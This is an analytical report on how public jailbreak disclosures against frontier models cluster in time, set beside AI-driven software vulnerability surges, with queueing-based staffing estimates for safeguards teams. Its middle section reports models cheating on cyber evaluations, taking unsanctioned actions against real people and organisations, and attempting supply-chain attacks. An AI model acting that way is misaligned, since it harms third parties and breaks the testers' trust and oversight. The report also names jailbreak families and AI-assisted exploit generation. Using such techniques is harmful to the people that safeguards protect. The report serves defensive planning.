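Both public reports that followed the launch were contested. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report behind the export controls on Fable 5, argued that its prompts were legitimate defensive requests and that the model had worked as intended. Willison quotes her and agrees. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic rejected the other report because it found that some of the outputs the hacker showed had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

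The findings on OpenAI's next model are less ambiguous. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each one by launch, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

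On 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper had sent to xAI the previous October. Less was reported in the autumn. AISI published no new jailbreak on its blog between August and late October, and most of its posts on safety failures in that period were about models that had acted without permission. For Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This claim differs from the earlier one about universal jailbreaks, because under the draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, a jailbreak scores lower if it is hard to obtain. One that works on many tasks but is known only to a few trusted testers could therefore fall short of critical.

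### The list and its count

The table gives the date each finding became public. The first four entries are historical background and are not counted. A dash marks an entry without a dated fix.

| First public | Jailbreak or weakness | Developers affected | Fix announced | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2023 | "Do Anything Now" | OpenAI | – | CNAS |
| 2023 | Automatically found text that transfers between models | Several | – | Willison |
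| April 2024 | Many-shot jailbreaking | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | By publication, at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| June 2024 | Skeleton Key | Google, Meta, OpenAI and others | By publication, at Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Early 2025 | Universal jailbreak from a public challenge | Anthropic | – | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Control over the start of an answer | Anthropic | – | Willison |
| Summer 2025 | Attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes, undated | Davies |
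| January 2026 | Harmful material split into harmless-looking parts | Anthropic | By publication | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Harmful answers in disguise | Anthropic | By publication | Anthropic |
| 17 February 2026 | Automated search against classifiers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Mitigations by publication | AISI |
| 26 February 2026 | Low-severity jailbreak of eight models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | – | 0DIN |
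| April 2026 | Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | CNAS |
| 9 June 2026 | The institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anthropic | – | Anthropic |
| 12 June 2026 | Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1 July 2026 | Willison |
| 22 June 2026 | Models that mistake a user's text for their own reasoning | OpenAI's open model and others | – | Willison |
| 9 July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | By 9 July 2026, for those reported | OpenAI |
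| 3 August 2026 | Universal jailbreak reported privately in October 2025 | xAI | – | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

Thirteen entries fall in the seven full quarters from January 2025 to September 2026. The quarterly counts are 1, 1, 1, 0, 4, 4 and 2. Their mean is 1.86 and their variance is 2.48, so the index of dispersion (variance divided by mean) is 1.3. If disclosures were independent and had a steady rate, an index at least this high would occur about a quarter of the time.

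Nearly all the extra variation comes from the difference between the two years. The index is below 1 within 2025 and within the first three quarters of 2026. So the counts look more like a single rise in the rate at the start of 2026 than a series of bursts. Part of that rise is probably real, since developers now publish outside testers' findings in more detail and models with stronger hacking skills attract more attention. The rise also comes partly from the list covering 2026 more closely than 2025.

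The result also depends on some debatable choices.

| Way of counting | Quarterly counts | Index | Chance of an index this high without clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 1, 1, 1, 0, 4, 4, 2 | 1.3 | 24% |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak dated to his private report | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1.2 | 33% |
| Possible members of the same family merged | 1, 1, 1, 0, 3, 3, 1 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Control over the start of an answer dated to the 2026 study, and the disputed Fable 5 claim added | 1, 0, 1, 0, 5, 5, 2 | 2.3 | 3% |

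The third row treats the two January entries as one family because the same change to Anthropic's classifiers addressed both. It also merges the jailbreaks the institute found in GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which may or may not exploit a common weakness. In the last row, moving one entry and adding another makes an unremarkable list look like strong evidence of clustering, so someone could arrive at either answer without adding anything false.

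A list this short could reveal only very strong clustering, and it doesn't. It is no evidence that jailbreaks arrive independently.

### Three apparent clusters

The dates are more useful when one asks what connects particular entries. Three groups stand out.

The February group looks most like chance. The institute's search method, the study of open models and the 0DIN report came out within ten days, but they concern different weaknesses and mostly different kinds of model. If ten disclosures were spread at random over the first nine months of 2026, there would be about a one-in-three chance that some ten-day period contained at least three of them. A shared conference deadline might explain why two research papers came out a day apart, but it would not mean the discoveries had a common cause.

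A common cause, the launch of Fable 5, best explains most of the June group. The institute's jailbreak, the Amazon report and the disputed claim all concern that model and became public within days of its launch. The institute had started its work earlier, and its finding appeared on launch day because Anthropic included it in the launch documents. Contagion may have contributed a little after that, although neither of the later reports seems to build on the institute's attack. The fourth June item, on models that misread a user's text, came from academic research and probably has nothing to do with the launch.

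The institute's findings from April to July form the third group. CNAS argues that the February search method "ushered in a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", which would make it a common cause of the later findings. That explanation is plausible but not well supported. The institute describes its attack on Fable 5 only as a mix of manual and automated methods. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to test nearly the same safeguards, spent about five days trying to apply the February method. It had some success with single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

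A simpler explanation for these findings is that they follow the release calendar. Davies reports that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. If a team always succeeds within days, its findings will cluster as much as the launches that prompt them. Mild contagion may also occur within the testing teams, since OpenAI notes that many of its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. But a developer that invites the institute to test a new model can expect at least one serious report around the launch and plan for it.

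### Jailbreaks that carry over between models

The 0DIN report, which covers eight models from five companies, gives the clearest dated example of a jailbreak that works across developers. That jailbreak was of low severity, and there is less evidence that the most serious jailbreaks transfer between developers as easily.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them combined simple, public techniques into tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but only for two of the four leading models tested. Against the best-protected models, old techniques may achieve little. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried thirty public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none got it to comply with a single harmful cyber request. (These were single requests, so the test says little about longer conversations.)

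Even small changes to the safeguards can make an attacker rework a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that produced a working attack on the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt it from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. Trajectory's simpler jailbreaks did not work on other tasks.

The February search method worked on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, but the institute ran a separate search for each. Both companies had to respond at about the same time, although a filter that blocked the text found for one system might not have protected the other. A search method is harder to defend against than a single jailbreak because an attacker can run it again. The institute therefore recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

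### How long it takes to find one

Fewer reports might arrive if jailbreaks are becoming harder to find, and Davies's figures are the best evidence that they are. His team jailbroke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack, but needed over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. He attributes the improvement to targeted work by developers rather than to greater capability, because more capable models were only slightly more robust in a large public competition.

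Results varied widely around these averages. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from some developers took about thirty minutes to break, while those from other developers took about five hours. A developer with strong safeguards only against biological misuse may receive few jailbreak reports in that field and many in others.

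The 2026 figures do not clearly continue the upward trend.

| Model | Time the institute needed | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in Davies's comparison | About 10 minutes | A successful jailbreak |
| Model released six months later | Over 7 hours | A successful jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Within 6 hours | A universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some steps of longer tasks |
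| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks, some for long tasks |

These times do not allow a fair comparison. OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies and let it see how the safety system reasoned about each request, neither of which a real attacker would have. The institute warned that its time on Fable 5 did not measure the model's relative robustness. Davies also says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so the times depend on the testers' skill as well as the models' defenses.

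The flow of reports also depends on how many hours people spend searching. If each discovery takes forty times as long but testers spend forty times as many hours, the number of reports stays the same. Computers now do much of the searching. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI processor, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after further mitigations. The developer chooses when to run a search like this, so the resulting reports are easier to schedule than those from outsiders.

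### Other failures that need the same people

A safeguards team may also have to deal with failures unrelated to jailbreaks, several of which became public in the second half of 2026. On 21 July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A more serious disclosure came on 4 August, when the institute said that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its tests (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026). On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the incident disclosed in August.

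The October analysis follows directly from the August incident, and the September evaluation may also have been a response to it. This apparent cluster could therefore come from a single incident, which can lead to several rounds of work without making further incidents more likely.

There is some evidence that the same staff handle both jailbreaks and these failures. The institute credits its Red Team with its February search method, its July report on cheating and its September simulations. The evidence is weaker for developers. Willison, citing Axios, wrote that three senior Anthropic staff were due to meet the US Commerce Department on 15 June about Fable 5. They included the head of safeguards and the leader of the team that tests the company's most advanced models. They would have had less time for a second serious problem that week, whether or not it involved a jailbreak.

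The threat reports in which developers describe misuse they have detected are a poor guide to timing. Each report typically covers cases from several months, so its date mostly reflects when the company finished writing it.

### What the public list leaves out

Most jailbreak reports are probably not public. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 published reports and 795 hidden ones, so about 10% were visible. Paying customers can see some of the hidden reports hundreds of days before they are published.

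Hiding reports at random makes clustering harder to see. If each report has the same independent chance p of becoming public, and the full set has an index of dispersion I, the index of the public reports is

1 + p(I − 1)

Suppose that all reports together have an index of 4, which means strong clustering. With p at 10%, the public ones would have an index of 1.3, the same as in the table above. A public count that looks almost random is therefore compatible with strong clustering in the reports a developer receives, and also with no clustering at all. The formula is only a guide, because the choice of what to publish is far from random.

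Confidentiality agreements are one reason so much is hidden. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that both OpenAI and Anthropic require them in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. If nobody warns the others, a jailbreak that affects four companies will appear only in one company's private records.

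Other practices create clusters. Many bounty programmes open for only a month or two and target a particular product, which encourages finders to save up reports. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March, and Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks after Fable 5 returned. Each could have brought in a backlog of older findings. Launch documents also group findings together in the public record. Outside testing of GPT-5.6 began on 3 June and went through several rounds, but the findings all became public on 9 July and count as one entry in the table.

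Publicity also affects the record, since a modest finding about a newly launched model can make headlines while a worse one about an old model may attract no attention. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme, so their models' weaknesses are less likely to enter the record. Google has argued that these programmes are the wrong tool because jailbreaks take long-term effort to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after only a few examples.

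Developers may also prefer not to keep good records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. The most dangerous people who find jailbreaks have no reason to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Jailbreaks found by such groups may become public only long after their discovery, if at all.

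Counting only severe jailbreaks would not solve the problem, because a jailbreak's severity changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale rates severity by comparing what a jailbreak unlocks with what other tools can already do. In its hypothetical example, a jailbreak that helped a model find a famous software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, and would score zero today.

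### Proposals for a shared register

One of the two main proposals for collecting better data comes from CNAS, which wants the US government to run a standing process through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the attacks, test them on other developers' models and rate their severity. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

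Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse that accepts jailbreak reports all year, grades them by a common standard and notifies every affected developer at once. After a limited embargo, finders could publish their work and receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988.

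Parts of this already exist. 0DIN coordinates disclosures across developers and publishes some of them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into the CERT center's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

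To help separate common causes from contagion, each record in a clearinghouse would need the dates of discovery and reporting, the models affected, and the finder's account of where the idea came from. It should also show which reports a single fix resolved.

Notifying every affected developer on the same day would probably make the public safer, but any outside experts the developers share would get more requests at once.

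## What surges of software vulnerabilities show about repair times

Software flaws already have a shared register, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. Each flaw that a vendor or researcher discloses through it gets a CVE identifier, a publication date and a list of affected products. In 2026, one new capability exposed many flaws at once, and the register recorded the result.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. This gave many discoveries a common cause. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos. Microsoft had averaged about 100 advisories a month before June. *There's only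 so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that the company issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October. This looks more like a lasting rise in the average than a burst, and a lasting rise calls for a larger permanent team rather than a reserve for occasional bad weeks.

### Companies with early access

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 companies that had early access to Mythos, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with 267 Chinese firms that had no access because Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. Mosk calculated how much each group's monthly vulnerability disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate in both groups, the difference between those changes is the effect of access. The Chinese firms had their own, weaker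 AI tools, so the comparison measures the effect of having Mythos rather than a weaker model, not the effect of having AI at all.

Disclosures by the companies with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per company each month on top of an average of 29. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the extra disclosures weren't mostly trivial. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the rise was only about 40%. However, that comparison stops in May, before the largest increases, because some of those firms may have gained access in June. A placebo test that moved the launch back a year showed no effect.

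Mosk measured repair times using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates. Before the launch, the 13 companies took about 109 days to fix a typical report. Afterwards they were, if anything, faster relative to other vendors, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The change in the share of reports fixed within 90 days is much less certain. That share was 28% before the launch, and the estimated change is so imprecise that the data fit anything from a collapse to a large improvement. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their own users.

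These measures would miss a queue of undisclosed flaws, which probably exists. Within a month of the launch, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 companies were publishing about 470 extra flaws a month, of all severities. At that pace, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. This calculation is rough because the two figures may cover different sets of organisations. Mosk accepts, though, that limited repair capacity may be delaying the disclosure of flaws.

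A company that finds its own flaws can let them wait while it handles outside reports at the usual speed. Before the launch, the average company with access published about 4 internally found flaws per month, and after it, 32. But outside reports also roughly tripled, mostly because of researchers who had no credited finds in 2024. That makes the lack of a measurable slowdown more impressive, at least for some of the richest software companies in the world.

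The surge also moved work to other companies. Researchers who had worked only on the 13 companies' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Part of the decline may continue a trend that began in 2025. These researchers, who had no access to Mythos, seem to have moved to code that the vendors' own searches had not yet reached, so a company without Mythos can get more reports because its competitors have it.

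Attackers did not obviously benefit from the extra disclosures. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The share fell because the companies were disclosing many more flaws that nobody was attacking, while the number exploited within three months of disclosure hardly changed, at about 6.5 a month. With numbers this small, Mosk could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

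### The backlog in open-source projects

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, much of which depends on a few maintainers. The backlog there is partly visible. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard for May, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives figures for the end of November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts every finding in Anthropic's public ledger, which is a much broader measure.

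| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Flaws disclosed to 281 projects | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | Openwall |
| September | All findings in the ledger | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% | VulnCheck |
| 2 November | All findings in the ledger | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% | VulnCheck |
| 30 November | Flaws in 680 projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

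VulnCheck, a security company, concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's dashboard and found that part of the criticism rests on a misreading. Most of the findings in the ledger may never have reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in early October, reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and names human validation as the bottleneck. The longest queue was therefore probably at Anthropic, where flaws were waiting for review.

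The maintainers' backlog grew too. If the November figure of 5,087 counts disclosed flaws, as the May figure did, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports in six months and fixed about 530 flaws. The number of unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to 4,460, even though the share fixed doubled. Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix, so the true backlog is smaller. But maintainers received more than six reports for each known fix, so the backlog would have grown even if the reports had arrived at a steady rate.

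The number of security reports a single project receives can rise abruptly. Willison quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, who received about 20 in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at, so he couldn't ignore them. Other projects have received lower-quality reports. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities.

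Someone who knows the code has to judge each report, including the bad ones. Górny (2026), who packages software for Gentoo Linux, describes this work in *The next circle of security hell* as deciding how much the flaw matters and then checking that any proposed fix is valid and breaks nothing else. Whether a bug is a security flaw can depend on how people use the program. Górny also worries that when one maintainer becomes unreliable, the burden passes to people further down the chain of dependent projects.

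Money may help maintainers sort and repair the influx. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and software companies for this purpose, according to the Atlantic Council. In October, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argued for more funding. But new recruits need time to learn an old codebase, so grants are better at preventing the next backlog than at clearing the current one.

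### Measured repair times

Two other papers from November 2026 measured how long repairs take. They used different start and end points, so their figures are hard to compare with each other or with Mosk's.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor receives a report | Vendor ships a fix | About 109 days | Mosk, companies with access, before the launch |
| Public disclosure | First dated fix | 13.3 days | Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 365 flaws |
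| Linux developers publish a fix | An Android kernel version includes it | 21.5 days | Shehada and Qian, 201 cases |
| Linux developers publish a fix | Pixel phone software includes it | 181 days | Shehada and Qian, 8 cases |

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) starts with 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. Its median of 13.3 days from public disclosure to first dated fix covers only the 365 flaws whose first dated fix came after disclosure. Including the 147 flaws whose fix and disclosure have the same recorded time, and the 13 with an earlier fix, would lower the median to a little over five days. The median also excludes 3,168 flaws with no dated fix. Many of these probably were fixed without anyone recording the date, but any that waited months for a fix or were never fixed would raise the median.

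Patch latency, as defined for jailbreaks, is measured from when the developer learns of the problem. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could not calculate it for any of the flaws they studied, because none of the records included the date the vendor received the report. The Zero Day Initiative does record that date, and the latency measured from it is about eight times as long as the median measured from disclosure. The samples differ in other ways, but much of the gap is presumably time that vendors spend working privately before they disclose anything.

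Even this well-kept record contains false bursts. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws listed 287 on its first day in 2021, though attackers had been using many of them for years. In all, 1,041 exploitation dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first attempt were the dates when someone published attack code. They could correct this only because they had kept the source of every date. A jailbreak register should do the same.

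In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) followed 17 flaws in Linux, on which Android is based. They chose flaws that AI agents had exploited on Android, so the sample isn't random. A fix has to pass from Linux into many versions of the Android kernel, the core of the phone's software, and then into each phone. Shehada and Qian therefore counted each combination of a flaw and a kernel version as a case. Of the 201 cases that had an observable vulnerable period and were later patched, 79 (39.3%) were still unpatched after 30 days.

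That figure excludes 518 patched cases without an observable vulnerable period, for instance because the fix was already in the kernel version when Google created it. It also excludes 915 cases with no patch. Shehada and Qian could work out a minimum exposure for 196 of the unpatched cases, and including them raises the median from 21.5 days to at least 71.4. Measuring only completed repairs underestimates the wait, and a growing backlog makes the error worse.

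### From published fix to installed fix

The 181 days a fix took to reach Pixel phones would matter less if attackers needed months to turn a fix into an attack. They used to need a lot of time and expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's tests of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Starting from fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped, the model produced working attacks on all six releases tested. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed.

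Anthropic had reported similar results with Mythos in June, for Windows as well as Firefox. Patches reach users slowly by comparison. Even Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to deliver a patch to 90% of registered devices, according to The Decoder. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the danger to anyone who has not installed it.

The industry's disclosure rules are designed for slower attackers. People who find a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic followed that convention in May, but now plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, though Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. Shorter deadlines protect users from attackers who have found the flaw independently, but give maintainers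 with a long backlog less time to repair it.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The harm from delaying a repair depends on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw in the meantime. Two studies from 2017 gave quite different rates. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stock of flaws each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in *Taking Stock* that 15% to 20% of flaws are found at least twice within a year, based on bug reports for products such as Android and the major browsers. Many people search those products for flaws, which may explain the higher rate.

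The closest thing to a 2026 figure for independent discovery is the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. VulnCheck counted 1,654, or 4.4% of all findings. The same number would be more than a quarter of the roughly 6,000 findings that Anthropic had reviewed a few weeks earlier. A duplicate also doesn't prove independent discovery, since a model may find the same flaw twice. The true rate could be well above or below the older estimates.

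It is becoming harder to tell whether discoveries of the same flaw were independent. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes someone who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about and whose AI agents found it well before a public patch existed. This was contagion rather than independent rediscovery, and a rumour was enough to cause it. The same could easily happen with jailbreaks. If news gets out that a certain kind of prompt works on a certain model, an automated search may find a working prompt, so an embargo that hides the details but not the topic might achieve little.

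### Where software and safeguards differ

A developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, so some of the delays above have no real equivalent for it. The 109 days between report and fix are a better comparison for a safeguards team than the 181 days a published fix took to reach a phone. But the 109-day comparison is too optimistic for downloaded models, because monitoring, classifiers and user limits all depend on controlling access, as The Decoder points out.

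The developer of a hosted model also doesn't have to publish its fix. An attacker can compare two versions of Firefox's code, but someone facing a new classifier can only send requests and see which get through. That takes longer and may get their account banned.

Building the fix is probably harder for safeguards than for software. Software fixes are often so narrow that they point attackers to the flaw, and PentesterLab (2026) suggests that maintainers may have to look beyond the exact faulty line for that reason. If a program mishandles a malformed file, maintainers can usually make it reject that file and still open all the others. Dangerous biology questions can't be separated as cleanly from a student's homework, as the extra false positives in Anthropic's 2025 test showed. Software patches can break things too, as Górny warns, but a maintainer can normally confirm that a particular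 flaw is gone. A safeguards team is trying to reduce the rate at which jailbreaks succeed, and has to decide how low is low enough and how many harmless requests it is willing to block.

One safeguard update may stop a whole family of jailbreaks, so a thousand jailbreak reports could require much less repair work than a thousand CVEs.

An AI developer's capacity to respond falls somewhere between that of Microsoft and that of rclone's maintainer. It has plenty of money and computing power, but few experts to judge the reports. Anthropic also had the money and computing power for Glasswing, but about 23,000 candidate flaws were still waiting for human review.

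## How clustering changes waiting times and staffing

Suppose one team fixes jailbreak reports one at a time, in the order they arrive. On average, a fix takes two days and a report arrives every two and a half days, so the team is busy 80% of the time (a utilisation of 0.8). It can keep up in the long run, but a report's typical wait depends heavily on whether reports arrive singly or in batches.

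### One team, one report at a time

We assume that fix times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two days, so most fixes take less than two days and a few take much longer. Under this distribution, the remaining time on an unfinished fix still averages two days, however long the team has already spent on it.

A new report has three sources of delay, as Myers explains in *CS 547 Lecture 25*, a set of university lecture notes. The team has to finish the reports that are already open, then any reports from the same batch that happen to come first, and then the report itself. In a batch of k reports, an average of (k − 1)/2 come first. If s is the average fix time and Q the average number of open reports, the average latency R is

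R = Qs + (k − 1)s/2 + s

By Little's law, the average number of open reports, Q, equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays open, R, so Q is 0.4R. Since s is two days, Qs is 0.8R, and the other two terms must add up to the remaining 0.2R. For single arrivals they add up to two days, so R is 10 days. For batches of five they add up to 4 + 2 = 6 days, so R is 30 days.

The team does the same amount of work in both cases. Only four of the extra 20 days come from waiting behind other reports in the same batch, and the other 16 come from a longer queue. On average, 12 reports are already open when a new batch arrives, compared with four when a single report arrives. Batches arrive every 12.5 days on average and take ten days to fix, so the next one often arrives before the team has finished the last. Even the first report in a batch has an average latency of 26 days,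 and the fifth has 34. *Applications of the M^X/semi-Markov/1 queue to road traffic* (2018) uses the same breakdown for vehicles that arrive in groups, where the whole group waits for the queue ahead and each vehicle then waits for those in front of it in the group.

Batches usually vary in size. If X is the batch size and ρ the utilisation, the average number of open reports is

ρ(1 + E[X²]/E[X]) / (2(1 − ρ))

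When batches arrive as a Poisson process, the index of dispersion is I = E[X²]/E[X], where X is the batch size. The average latency is (1 + I)/2 times what it would be for single arrivals. Batches of five have an index of 5, so they triple the average latency.

Latency rises further when batch sizes vary. Myers also considers geometrically distributed batches, in which small batches are common and large ones rare. If such batches average five reports, the index is 9 and the average latency is 50 days, compared with 30 days when every batch has exactly five. The earlier example, in which one delivery in ten contained ten reports, would have an average latency of about 34 days, even though its batches averaged only 1.9 reports.

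Latency also rises steeply as the team approaches full utilisation. In the table, the average fix always takes two days and only the number of reports changes.

| Utilisation | Average latency, single arrivals | Average latency, batches of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 days | 12 days |
| 0.8 | 10 days | 30 days |
| 0.9 | 20 days | 60 days |
| 0.95 | 40 days | 120 days |

Reports wait longer, on average, when they arrive in batches of five at a team that is idle half the time than when they arrive singly at a team that is busy 80% of the time. Utilisation alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a team has enough capacity.

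A developer that has promised to fix every jailbreak within a month will care more about the slowest fixes than about the average. At a utilisation of 0.8, about 5% of reports take longer than 30 days to fix when they arrive one at a time, compared with about 37% when they arrive in batches of five.

To bring the average back to 10 days despite the batches, the team needs 40% more capacity. It would have to fix 0.7 reports a day instead of 0.5, which means cutting the average time per fix from two days to about 1.4. About 4% of reports would then take longer than 30 days. But the team would be idle three days in seven, so a manager who looked only at utilisation would probably think it was overstaffed.

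### Many people working in parallel

A larger developer may have many engineers, each working on a different report. Adding engineers lets more reports progress at once but doesn't speed up any single fix. Suppose an average of five reports arrive each day and each takes one engineer two days. If no report had to wait, an average of ten would be in progress. Ten engineers could not keep up, because they would lose working time whenever fewer than ten reports were open and could never make it up.

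The number of extra people depends on how much the number of jobs varies. With unlimited staff and single, independent arrivals, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. The square-root staffing rule sets the number of people at

R + β√R

where R is now the average number of jobs in progress and β depends on how rarely the developer wants to run short. Suppose it wants jobs to outnumber people at most 5% of the time. Under a normal approximation, β is 1.645 and the rule gives 15.2, so 16 people are enough.

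*Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains why large operations find this rule attractive. The margin grows only with the square root of the workload, so it shrinks as a share of the workload. A team with ten jobs in progress needs about 50% more people than jobs, while a team with a hundred needs about 17% more. The larger team can therefore be busier and still have few delays.

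Staffing needs a larger margin when reports arrive in batches. If batches of n reports arrive independently, the variance of the number of jobs in progress is R(n + 1)/2, where R is the average number in progress. For batches of varying size the variance is R(1 + I)/2, so it is multiplied by the same factor, (1 + I)/2, as the single team's latency. With ten jobs in progress on average and batches of five, the variance is 30 and the standard deviation about 5.5, and the normal approximation now gives just over 19 people.

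That approximation gives slightly too many staff for single arrivals and too few for batches, because batches produce very high counts more often than a normal distribution does. *On the Distributions of Infinite Server Queues with Batch Arrivals* (Daw and Pender, 2019) derives the exact distribution for unlimited staff. By its formula, more than 19 jobs are in progress 5.7% of the time, so a strict 5% target requires 20 people.

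Assuming unlimited staff is optimistic. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues point out that jobs queue when everyone on a real team is busy, so they stay open longer and the approximation tends to understate delays. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) gives a step-by-step formula for a finite team, which produces the last two rows of the table.

| Method and target | Single arrivals | Batches of five |
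|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation: more jobs than people at most 5% of the time | 16 | 19 |
| Exact, unlimited staff: same target | 15 | 20 |
| Exact, finite team: same target | 16 | 21 |
| Exact, finite team: a whole new batch can start at once at least 95% of the time | 17 | 25 |

A developer that hired 16 people on the assumption that reports come singly would have more jobs than people 3.6% of the time if reports did come singly, and 19% of the time if they came in batches of five.

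The last row matters if delay is dangerous from the first day. A team with one person free can start immediately on a report that arrives alone, but on only one of five that arrive together. Daw and colleagues treat these as separate targets, and the stricter one requires four more people for batches but only one more for single arrivals.

### When batches get larger

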